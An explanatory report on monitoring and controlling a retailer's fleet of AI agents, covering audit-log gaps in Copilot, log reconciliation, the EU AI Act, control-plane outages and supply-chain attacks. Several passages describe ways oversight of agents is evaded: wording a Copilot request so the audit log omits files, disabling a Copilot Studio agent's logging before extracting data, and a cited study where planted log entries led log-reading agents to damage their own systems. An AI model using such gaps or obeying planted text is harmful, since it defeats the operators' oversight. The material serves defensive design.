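On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that this list was sometimes empty while trying to trigger log entries to test a product. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that the fault was easy to reproduce. Asking Copilot to summarise a file normally produced an entry that listed the file, but if the user also asked it not to link to the file, the entry left the file out. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used this to hide which confidential documents they had read, and an employee who simply didn't want a link could have caused the same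 omission by accident.

Korman is the main source for Microsoft's response. After Korman reported the fault, Microsoft classified it as "important", one level below "critical", and set 17 August for the full fix. It declined to issue a public vulnerability number, saying customers didn't need to do anything, and said on 14 August that it had no plans to tell them. Some customers may still have needed to know that their records had gaps, even though they had nothing to install. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already shown the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. For at least a year, an investigator could have mistaken a missing entry for evidence that nobody had opened the file.

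The fix appears to have worked. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports a test in which the tester asked Copilot for a summary with no link or reference, and the log listed the files. One successful request doesn't rule out other gaps. Korman thinks most organisations that used Copilot before 18 August probably have incomplete logs. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries.

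Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how researchers at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the changes to appear in the log. The log was missing four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: removing an agent's sign-in requirement, switching off the recording of its conversations, sharing it and publishing a new version.

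These gaps were worse in combination. Somebody allowed to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log, published it and then extracted its data from outside, and none of these steps would have been logged. Microsoft confirmed the fault and was logging all four events by October 2025. In November, two of them were again missing from the log in Datadog's tests. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce this, while Knowles reported that the problem persisted.

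### Checking the log against something else

Finding what a log has left out requires a second source that doesn't depend on the same software. The researchers who tested the designs for enforcement points used a separate sensor in the kernel for this. The retailer can check its log of refunds against the payment company's list.

The refund agents make about 23,040 refunds a day. If the audit log has that many records for Friday but the payment company lists 23,052 payments, at least 12 payments have no audit record. They may have bypassed the gateway, or the gateway may have lost the records. The retailer should match the entries one by one, using an ID that the gateway sends with each payment, because one missing record and one duplicate would cancel out in the totals. It should also look for records without payments, since these may mean that customers are still waiting for money. Comparing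 amounts would also catch the faulty gateway that recorded a $600 refund as $60.

Other actions that change something usually leave a trace elsewhere. The email provider has a list of sent messages, suppliers have records of orders, and the database keeps its own history of changes. Reading is harder to check, because an agent can read a customer's file without changing anything. The Copilot fault involved reads, which may partly explain why it lasted so long. The best second record of reads is a log kept by the system that holds the data, if that system can tell the agent apart from other callers.

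Where no second source exists, the retailer can perform a known action and look for its record, as Knowles did. A test agent could perform every type of action each night, including a read, a refused refund and a change to its own settings. It should phrase some requests in unusual ways, since the wording of the request emptied Copilot's list. The regression in Copilot Studio is a good reason to keep running these tests after a fix.

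### How much to keep

The retailer's agents make 2.88 million tool calls a day. The storage needed to keep six months of records depends almost entirely on how much of the context each record includes.

| What each record contains | Size | Per day | Six months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IDs, hashes and labels | 524 bytes | 1.5 GB | 0.28 TB |
| The fields above, with inputs and replies | 4 KB | 11.5 GB | 2.1 TB |
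| The model's full context as well | 100 KB | 288 GB | 53 TB |

The first size is the average that Shah and Kathrotia measured, and the table assumes one record per call. Agents that work by looking at a screen need far more storage because an auditor needs the original images. A thousand transfers with full screenshots can take gigabytes.

Even 53 terabytes is affordable to store. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, the bill is about $1,050 a month, compared with $14,400 a day for the models. Much of the data is repetition, because the harness resends the conversation with every request. In a task of 20 rounds, only about a tenth of the text is new, so storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash would reduce the 53 terabytes to about five. Searching the records and writing them quickly may cost more than storing them, and heavy logging can overload a system.

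Sampling, or keeping only some of the records, is normal for monitoring speed and errors. It is unsuitable for the basic audit record because an auditor asks about a particular refund, and a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling individual calls is even worse. If the system kept each record with a probability of 10%, there would be only a one in a thousand chance that all three records for the kettle survived.

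It makes more sense to keep the short record of every call and sample the full context by complaint. The system should choose which complaints to keep in full after they are finished. It can then keep every complaint with a refusal, a human review or an unusually large payment, plus a random 1% of the rest. The retailer could also keep the full context of every call that issues a refund, which takes only about 0.4 terabytes over six months.

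### Privacy and the people who read the records

A full record of a complaint contains the customer's name, address and purchases, and sometimes an account of an illness or a divorce. Copying all of that into a log that nobody can alter would make it very hard to delete.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the text in a separate store, encrypted or with restricted access, and putting only a hash of it in the chain. If the retailer later deletes a customer's email, the chain remains valid and still shows that an email existed. An ordinary hash doesn't adequately hide short items such as email addresses, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret, prevents this. Deleting text can make auditing harder, though. If an agent saved something from a conversation in shared memory, the retailer needs to keep that part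 of the conversation for as long as the memory lasts, or nobody will be able to trace where the memory came from.

Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, says that if a log shows Copilot opened files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot accessed them only briefly during a search.

Different readers need different parts of the log. An accountant needs the amount, the authority and the confirmation, but seldom the customer's email. To repair a fault, the payments team needs the agent's instructions and inputs, but only for a few complaints at a time. A security investigator may need everything, for a limited period and with a second person's approval. The system should also record every search of the log, because reading it can reveal customers' data.

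People will never read most records. Someone who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, or one in a thousand of a single day's calls. Software therefore has to check the records first. Fixed rules can flag payments without a parent record, approvals used twice, decisions made under an outdated policy version, and first entries with no second entry. People can then read the flagged records, along with a small random sample of ordinary complaints to find problems that no rule describes.

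A language model can help explain an unusual case, but the records include text that outsiders wrote. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, attackers sent requests designed to leave misleading entries in a system's logs, and the AI agents that read the logs then damaged their own systems. An agent that reads the retailer's audit records should therefore not be able to issue refunds or change policies.

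### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act cover these logs, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They distinguish the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
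| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act lists specific details to record, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For most other systems, it doesn't specify the fields. It doesn't require hash chains or comparison with a second source, so a log could meet the wording of Article 12 and still be easy to edit. Both six-month periods are minimums. The right period depends on the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

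The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, lists high-risk uses that include sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring exams, deciding who can obtain a loan and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. Refunds aren't on the list, so the retailer's 40 refund agents are probably outside these duties. An agent that ranked job applicants or decided which customers could pay in instalments would probably be covered. An AI system that used the audit log to score the performance of the people who review refunds could also be covered, because that could count as managing workers.

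The duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards were late. The amending law, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 alone, and it took effect on 27 July, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The new dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

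| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

According to the same timeline, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October, and it covers quality management. The EU therefore has no official logging standard yet that a company could follow so that regulators presume it complies.

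If the retailer rents a recruitment agent that runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold most of the logs, and the retailer must keep only those "under its control". The contract should therefore state which records the vendor will keep, for how long, and how quickly the retailer can get a copy. Six months will rarely be long enough for payment records, since tax and accounting rules usually require a company to keep its financial records for years.

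## Outages and faulty updates in the control plane

The retailer's agents now depend on a few shared services, mainly the gateway, the policy engine and the registry, for nearly everything they do. A fault in one of these services can stop all 500 agents at once or leave them all without limits.

### Blocked or unchecked

When the policy engine doesn't respond, a fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system lets it through. A policy engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. The retailer's agents make about 86,000 calls in that time, so each month the retailer has to block that many calls or let them through unchecked.

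About 690 of those calls are refunds, worth just over $41,000. If the system fails closed, those customers wait, and if it fails open, the agents pay them all. Most refunds follow the rules, so the loss from failing open would usually be small. But it has no upper limit, because the $200 cap isn't enforced during those 43 minutes and an agent could follow a planted instruction to refund $6,000. The retailer has this choice only while the gateway is running and the policy engine behind it is down. If the gateway itself goes down, no refund can go out, because the gateway holds the payment credential.

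Research systems tend to fail closed. According to Fatmi, Faramesh refuses an action if its decision service crashes or times out. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a system that rejects a request if it can't reach the service that tracks withdrawn authority, so that an attacker can't keep using an old certificate by cutting the system off from that service. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design for robots that also fails closed, but acknowledges that this can cause failures in time-critical work.

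The log needs a separate label for unchecked actions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls them "unevaluated" and warns that every reliability estimate will be too high if they are counted as compliant and too low if they are counted as violations. With that label, the retailer could later run the 690 refunds through the policy and find the ones the policy would have refused.

Agents also need to tell a fault from a refusal, because it makes sense to retry later after a fault, but a refusal calls for a change of plan. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* describes an Amazon gateway that lacked permission to access its policy engine. The request failed with an internal error, which the tester at first took for an ordinary refusal, although the gateway had never evaluated the policy.

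### Why failures come together

If each check fails independently 0.1% of the time and nothing retries, a task with 200 checks has an 18% chance of at least one failed check (1 − 0.999^200). Retrying each failed check once would cut that chance to about 0.02%.

Real failures are rarely independent, because all the checks use the same software, the same rules and often the same database. Suppose the month's 43 minutes of downtime come in one block. At four calls a minute, a task with 200 calls lasts 50 minutes, so only about 0.2% of the month's tasks overlap the outage. But the outage affects all 500 agents at once, and a retry a few seconds later fails too.

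After 43 minutes, about 2,600 requests to the payment company are waiting. The retailer has reserved 100 requests a minute for refunds and new complaints use 60 of them, so clearing the backlog extends the disruption by about an hour unless the accounts agents give up some of their share.

Each dependency also adds downtime. If every call needs the gateway, the policy engine and the identity service, and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, expected downtime rises to about 130 minutes a month. Putting all three on one database could reduce that figure, but a database failure would then take down all of them, possibly along with the tools for repairing them.

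### Different actions, different defaults

The retailer doesn't need one answer for everything:

| Action | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order in hand | Proceed | A customer is waiting and nothing changes |
| Read many customers' records | Wait | Nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Issue a refund | Wait | The money may not come back |
| Change a price | Wait | The old price still works |
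| Send a standard "we're looking into it" reply | Proceed | Staff have already approved the text |
| Pass a case to a person | Proceed | It gets the customer help |
| Suspend an agent | Proceed | Operators may need this most during a fault |

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) makes the same division for robots. Its software refuses ordinary actions when a check fails, but a separate policy can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking for human help, each under narrow conditions. An office agent may need something similar, because stopping isn't always harmless. If the policy engine fails after an agent cancels a customer's order but before it creates the replacement, the agent could be allowed only to restore the old order.

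Microsoft lets administrators choose how each access policy for employees' sign-ins works during an outage. By default, Microsoft says, its backup service uses information from the start of a person's session when it can't get current information. An administrator can turn this off for a sensitive application, and the service then denies access whenever it can't evaluate a condition. This stricter setting can block more people than intended. For example, the service can't look up who has a certain role during an outage, so a policy that applies only to staff with that role also blocks people without it.

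### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage that lasted over four hours and affected all of the company's services. The cause was an ordinary infrastructure failure, not an agent's action.

OpenAI ran its models on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. To improve reliability, engineers added a monitoring service to every machine in every cluster. Each copy sent the cluster's control plane resource-intensive requests, which took more work to process in larger clusters. Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, explains one common reason for this in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (2024). Kubernetes doesn't index its records by machine, so a request for the programs on one machine can require reading the list for the whole cluster. If every machine makes such a request, a cluster 100 times larger gets about 10,000 times the load.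 OpenAI's test cluster was too small to reveal the problem.

The models should have kept running without the control plane, but they found each other through DNS, which depended on the control plane. DNS turns a service's name into its network address. Each machine stored recent addresses for a while, so services kept working at first and the rollout continued. The stored addresses expired over the next 20 minutes.

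| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 pm | The change starts to reach the clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Engineers identify the cause; customers start to notice |
| 3:20 pm | The change has reached every cluster |
| 3:40 pm | The disruption peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

Engineers knew the cause within three minutes of the first alert, but they needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service, and the control plane was too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface and added servers to the control plane until they regained enough control to remove the service.

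Mauskop disputes one detail, saying that a Kubernetes DNS server needs the control plane when it starts but can then answer from memory. Render learned this in January 2022, when its staff rebooted machines that ran both the control plane and DNS, and the DNS servers couldn't restart. Based on Render's experience, Mauskop guesses that something similar happened at OpenAI. Render moved its DNS servers onto other machines, and when a monitoring service overwhelmed several of its control planes in May 2024, programs that were already running kept working.

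The retailer's system could fail in the same way. Suppose that, for monitoring, each agent's harness asks the registry for the complete list of agents once a minute. The registry returns 100 entries a minute in a test with ten agents, but 250,000 with 500 agents. If the gateway also looks up each tool's address in the registry, these requests can overload the registry and stop refunds. If operators sign in to the registry through the gateway, they can't get in to turn the monitoring off.

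### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's outage started with a policy. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout was affected, reproduces Google's incident report in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's Service Control checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within its quota. The service runs separately in each region, but the policies it reads reach every region within seconds.

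On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region. The code couldn't handle blank fields, but the gradual release didn't expose the fault because no policy used the code yet. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares this to laying land mines across the regions. Two weeks later, somebody inserted a policy with unintended blank fields. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

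Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had a "red button" to turn it off, and the shutoff took effect everywhere within 40 minutes. In the largest regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting servers all read from the same database and overloaded it. Google's public status page was also down, and its first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

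In *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, Congdon (2025) suggests that the engineers may have trusted the gradual release without realising that the new code wasn't running, or may have thought the red button was enough protection. The button worked as designed, but people could use it only after they had diagnosed a failure that was already worldwide.

Google promised several remedies:

- separating Service Control's functions, so that a failed check no longer stops requests
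- spreading global policy data gradually, with time to detect problems
- putting changes to critical software behind switches that are off by default
- testing how the software handles errors
- adding random delays between retries
- keeping its monitoring and customer notices working during an outage

The first remedy is a promise to fail open, which makes sense for a quota because a customer who exceeds one for 40 minutes does little harm. Google doesn't say in its report whether authorisation checks would also fail open. The retailer could let its agents exceed a rate limit during a fault but should still hold refunds that nobody can check. It should also test its policy engine with blank and malformed rules before release, because a policy can crash software as easily as new code can.

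Services at Cloudflare, which relays and protects internet traffic, started to fail seven minutes after Google's failure began. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, attribute the outage to an outside cloud provider that they don't name. Many Cloudflare products kept their settings in one store, and part of that store depended on the provider.

Cloudflare's access service failed closed that afternoon and rejected every login that depended on a person's identity. Its AI gateway returned errors for up to 97% of requests. Engineers let the service that distinguishes people from bots fail open by switching off a check, so visitors could get through but a token could be used more than once. Some records of administrators' commands were never saved. An emergency control for disconnecting the company's client software from its network was unavailable because it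 relied on the same store.

### When an agent platform stops

On 11 November 2026, users could no longer start new runs of Workspace Agents, which work inside companies' ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Unable to start new Workspace Agent runs* (2026) called this a full outage. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026) reports that it lasted nine hours and 42 minutes, until the next morning UTC, and that OpenAI posted only two updates, neither of which gave a cause.

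It is also unclear from the updates whether runs already in progress continued. This would make little difference to the retailer, because a typical complaint takes about five minutes and most of the refund agents would run out of work soon after new runs stopped. Over the whole outage, they would miss about 9,300 refunds, worth $559,000. An outage of that length exceeds the total downtime that 99.9% availability allows over 13 months.

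The platform's Workspace Agents had already had elevated errors for an hour and 20 minutes in July (Pulsetic, *Elevated errors for Workspace Agent*, 2026) and for over four hours in August (Pulsetic, *Users may experience an increase in error rates in Workspace Agents*, 2026). On 4 December, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) reported another problem, which was still under investigation at the time.

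OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025) attributes an earlier failure to a permissions update on 2 October 2025 that applied a very restrictive role to every business and education workspace. The role overrode existing permissions, so users lost the coding agent Codex, agent mode and MCP connectors. The update also made a recording feature available in some workspaces where administrators had switched it off. OpenAI took 41 minutes to detect the fault, and full recovery took six and a half hours, partly because old permissions stayed in caches.

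A local override can shorten such an outage. In late April 2026, OpenAI found that its system had automatically disabled write actions for some workspace connectors, and it fixed the problem on 5 May. Pingoru's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026) reports that administrators could turn the actions back on themselves in the meantime. An override is useful only if administrators can tell a mistaken block from a deliberate one, so the retailer should attach a reason and a contact to every central restriction.

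### A local copy of the rules

If each gateway server keeps a copy of the policy, refunds can continue while the central policy service is down. The copy needs an expiry date because a server can keep applying a rule after it has been withdrawn.

Suppose staff discover that the shared memory's recall note about a kettle is false and ban the refunds that rely on it. A gateway server that can't fetch the new rule keeps allowing them, at a cost of $48 a minute across all the refund agents. A longer expiry keeps the agents working through longer outages but raises the possible loss:

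| Copy expires after | Largest loss from the old rule | Comparable outages it would outlast |
|---|---:|---|
| 15 minutes | $720 | None of those above |
| 1 hour | $2,880 | Google's, in its smaller regions |
| 5 hours | $14,400 | Also Google's largest regions, Cloudflare's and OpenAI's in 2024 |
| 24 hours | $69,120 | Also OpenAI's in November 2026 |

An hour seems reasonable for rules about refunds, and rules about reading stock levels could last a day. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a strict version of this time limit, in which every agent in a zone halts if its authority has gone too long without renewal. It acknowledges that anyone able to keep the network cut could then stop all the agents, and recommends a second route to the service that renews their authority.

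Claude Code's default favours keeping people working. According to Anthropic, it fetches an organisation's central settings at startup and hourly after that. If a fetch fails, it uses its last copy, and a machine that has never had a copy starts without the central settings. Administrators can make it exit instead, but then nobody can start Claude Code while the settings server is unreachable. Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can still lag behind a new policy.

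Gateway servers can copy rules, but they can't safely copy a shared total such as the refund allowance. The retailer could give each of four servers $2,000 to use only when that server is cut off, which would limit the overspend to $8,000. That would pay for 133 average refunds, or a little over eight minutes' worth.

A cache also doesn't help if the rule inside it is faulty. To prevent repeats of two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare adopted an approach it calls "fail stale". If software can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked, and it fails open or closed only if no such version exists. This would handle a policy with blank fields, but it wouldn't catch a readable policy with a $10,000 cap instead of a $200 one.

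Microsoft's backup sign-in system shows how much separation a dependable fallback can require. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that it has its own infrastructure and network paths, and always handles a small share of logins to confirm that it works. According to Microsoft, it accepts only people who have used the same app and device in the past three days. It also extends sessions past their normal limits and may miss recent role changes, though it receives notices of revoked tokens.

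### Cells and staged updates

The retailer could divide its agents into five cells of 100, each with eight refund agents and its own gateway and policy engine. If each cell still fails for 43 minutes a month, the total number of affected calls remains about 86,000, but the cells no longer have to fail at the same time. While one cell is down, the orchestrator can send the waiting complaints to the 32 refund agents in the others. The retailer would have to maintain five copies of the gateway and policy engine, and the other four cells would each need a quarter more capacity to take over all the work of a failed one.

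Google already had separate regions, but they all received the faulty policy within seconds. Updates therefore need to reach one cell at a time, with a pause after each one. Cloudflare now sends some changes first to a segment that serves only its free customers. The retailer might start with agents that write stock reports, but those agents would never trigger a fault in the refund rules. The first cell therefore also needs a few refund agents working on test orders.

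Staging also slows down urgent changes. If the ban on kettle refunds reached one cell every 30 minutes, the last cell would receive it after two hours, and the delays would cost $2,880 in total. A fast route for restrictions would avoid these delays, but OpenAI's faulty update in October 2025 was mainly a restriction. The fast route should probably allow only a few simple actions that staff have already tested, such as suspending one agent or one tool.

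Work on safety can also cause an outage. In February 2026, as part of the same resilience programme, Cloudflare automated the removal of customers' internet address ranges. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new task was meant to request only ranges awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank and the server returned every range. Because the task withdrew ranges gradually, an engineer was able to stop it after about 1,100 of 4,306. Restoring those ranges took most of the six-hour incident.

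Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. The retailer's breaker could pause any job that disables more than five agents in a minute. Somebody must be able to override it, because deliberately shutting down many agents in an emergency would also trigger it.

### Monitoring, emergency access and rehearsal

OpenAI's outage is a good reason to limit how much load monitoring can put on the control plane. The registry could reserve 90% of its capacity for agents and operators and reject monitoring requests that exceed the other 10%. Operators would then lose some measurements when the system is busiest, which is often when they want them. Audit records shouldn't count towards that limit. If the central log is unavailable, the gateway can save them on its own disk and send them later. The disk easily holds a full day's records.

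Operators also need emergency access that doesn't depend on the system they are repairing. OpenAI had no such access to its control planes in 2024 and promised to build it. Cloudflare had emergency routes, but only a few people could use them, and the routes covered few tools. It has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services. Emergency access needs protection because anyone who steals it can get past the normal checks.

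Administrators need to grant emergency permissions before an emergency happens. For example, customers of Amazon's AgentCore can encrypt their policies with their own key. According to AWS, if that key becomes unusable, staff can still list the policies, but only if an administrator has already granted them four particular permissions. The retailer should keep a list of such permissions outside its own systems, along with instructions for pausing refunds directly at the payment company.

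Testing whether these measures work requires causing failures on purpose. Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026, and OpenAI promised tests in which its services have to run without the control plane. Customers can't always run such tests on services they rent. Microsoft tests its backup sign-in system monthly, but it doesn't include every customer each month and offers no way for customers to run their own tests.

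The retailer could rehearse an outage by switching off the policy engine in one cell for ten minutes on a quiet morning. At worst, that would affect 4,000 calls and delay 32 refunds. Staff should check that payments wait when no valid copy of the rules is available, that the log marks unchecked reads as unevaluated, and that the engineer on duty can sign in by the emergency route. If the gateway's copy of the rules lasts an hour, a ten-minute rehearsal will test only that copy, so at least one rehearsal should run until the copy expires. Cached addresses hid OpenAI's fault in the same way for the first 20 minutes.

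## Theft and misuse of the control plane's own powers

Anyone who takes over the retailer's control plane can deliberately cause the same disruption as an outage. The gateway holds credentials for the payment company, the model providers and many other services. The registry and the policy engine can change the tools, instructions and limits of all 500 agents. The control plane also keeps the records that investigators would need afterwards.

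A thief with one refund agent's credential still has to go through the gateway, which caps each refund at $200 and all refunds together at $75,000 an hour. With the gateway's own payment credential, the thief could bypass those caps and send requests straight to the payment company, which accepts 300 a minute. At the average refund of $60, the retailer could lose over $1 million an hour, and none of it would appear in the gateway's log. The retailer therefore needs some limits that its control plane can't change. It could ask the payment company to enforce a daily total and to return money only to the card that paid, and it could set spending limits in its accounts with the model providers.

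### Four kinds of misuse

The control plane's powers can reach the wrong hands in four ways, and each leaves different evidence:

| Kind of misuse | Example at the retailer | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised software | An update to the gateway secretly copies the payment credential | Nothing, because copying it isn't a tool call |
| Excessive administrative role | A contractor hired to register agents can also take over the payroll program | A change that the system permitted |
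| Impersonated user | An outsider gets an agent to act as the finance director | The finance director's name |
| Misuse by an authorised person | An engineer raises the refund cap for ten minutes to help a friend | A valid policy change under the engineer's name |

A stricter sign-in process would do little about most of these, because the software, the contractor and the engineer all have legitimate access.

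### The LiteLLM gateway, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use models from over 100 providers. It had 96 million downloads in a month, according to the identity company Okta (2026). On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. They collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that ran them. Customers who used the official packaged version were safe because it specified the exact version of each component.

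The security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data in *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). It linked 118,829 sets of data from automated build machines to 2,488 company domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated the breach at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). The archive contains 433,909 files, so the two firms may be counting the same material in different ways.

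These figures measure how much the attackers collected better than how many companies were affected. At 96 million downloads a month, about 90,000 would normally occur in 40 minutes, fewer than the number of sets of data in the archive. One installation could have produced several sets, and the risk may have lasted longer than 40 minutes, since LiteLLM's warning covers installations over more than five hours. Many files also contain secrets but nothing that identifies their owner, so nobody can warn the companies concerned.

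The attack did confirmed harm to at least one company, Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told those experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. Mercor had earlier said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men over alleged membership of the group behind the attack.

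LiteLLM's founders named three weaknesses in their release system: all its steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived credentials, and a security scanner ran without a fixed version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The company replaced its credentials and paused releases for a week. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes a rebuilt system with isolated steps and short-lived credentials. The company also began signing its packaged versions.

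### The Microsoft Entra role, reported in March 2026

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for staff who manage agents' identities in Entra. Researchers at the security company Silverfort found that somebody with only this role could also take over the identities of applications unrelated to agents (*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*). Anyone who took over a highly privileged application gained its privileges, potentially including control of the company's whole directory.

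An attacker first needed an account with the role, which was not yet widely used, but suitable targets were common. Hackread's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Flaw Enabled Tenant Takeover via Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that about 99% of business networks have at least one highly privileged application identity.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April. Attempts to use the role on other applications now fail, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) names no victims, but advises organisations to check their logs for suspicious changes to privileged applications. This is sensible because the fix presumably doesn't reverse earlier takeovers.

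A role's name and description are therefore weak evidence of what it allows. The retailer could give the role to a test account and try to change a harmless application that isn't an agent. The attempt should fail, and staff should repeat the test whenever Microsoft changes the role.

### The ServiceNow flaw, published in January 2026

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as an employee's request for a new laptop. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), published on 12 January, is the official record of a flaw in certain versions of two ServiceNow products, one for AI agents and one that connects the company's chatbot to outside services. Someone without an account could use the flaw to act as an existing user and do whatever that user was allowed to do.

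Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered the flaw and, in a demonstration, used an agent to create a new administrator account. He told TechInformed that the more agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive actions, the more an attacker can do. Unused agents add to the risk, so AppOmni recommends removing them.

There was no known exploitation when the flaw became public. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes a 14 January assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". That assessment was made two days after publication, so it provides little evidence about later attacks on customers who were slow to update. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow as saying that on 30 October 2025 it updated most of the systems it hosts. ServiceNow also supplied updates to customers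 who run their own systems.

Such an attack is hard to investigate because, as Costello warns, the conversation logs don't show whether somebody impersonated the user. At the retailer, an investigator reading the log would suspect the finance director. Each record should therefore include how the user signed in and from which network address, so that the investigator can spot a request from somewhere the director has never worked.

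### A second attack on LiteLLM

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version. Martin reports about 49,000 downloads and says the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the release. Five days later, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) found no source linking this attack to the one in March. The October attack is a useful test of the usual defences because LiteLLM had adopted several of them after the March attack.

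### Credentials that work once

A credential that permits only one action is of little use to a thief. Suppose the payment company could issue the gateway a token for one refund on one order, valid for a minute. The agents make 16 refunds a minute, so a thief who copied the gateway's memory would get about 16 tokens, each usable only for a refund that a customer was already about to receive. Okta also recommends tying each token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so that no other program can use it.

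Malware that stays in the gateway could still request tokens for refunds it had invented. The service that issues tokens should therefore run separately and check the policy and the refund allowance itself. That service then needs the strongest protection, since it has the power that the gateway used to have. Okta, which sells products for this purpose, says that spreading authorisation across services is less vulnerable than a central gateway, which is one argument for having several control planes.

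One forgotten long-lived key can undo all this. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Its staff deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key, which still worked in October. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports a similar lapse at Zeabur, a hosting company. Its administrators' tokens had no expiry date, and the company had not replaced them since January 2024, even after a breach in August. In October, an intruder read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts.

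The retailer's list of credentials should include the copies that its suppliers hold. If the gateway stores keys for 60 services and each key takes 15 minutes to replace, one person would need 15 hours to replace them all. The attacker in October started using stolen keys in less than five hours, so software should do most of the replacing, beginning with the payment credential. Storing a fake payment credential beside the real one would be an inexpensive way to detect theft, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the fake.

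### Separate duties

No single account should be able to change a rule, benefit from the change and remove the evidence. The retailer could divide the work like this:

| Duty | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Write and approve rules | Run the gateway or use its credentials |
| Operation | Install updates, restart services, suspend agents | Change rules or delete records |
| Audit | Read every record, including administrators' actions | Change anything |

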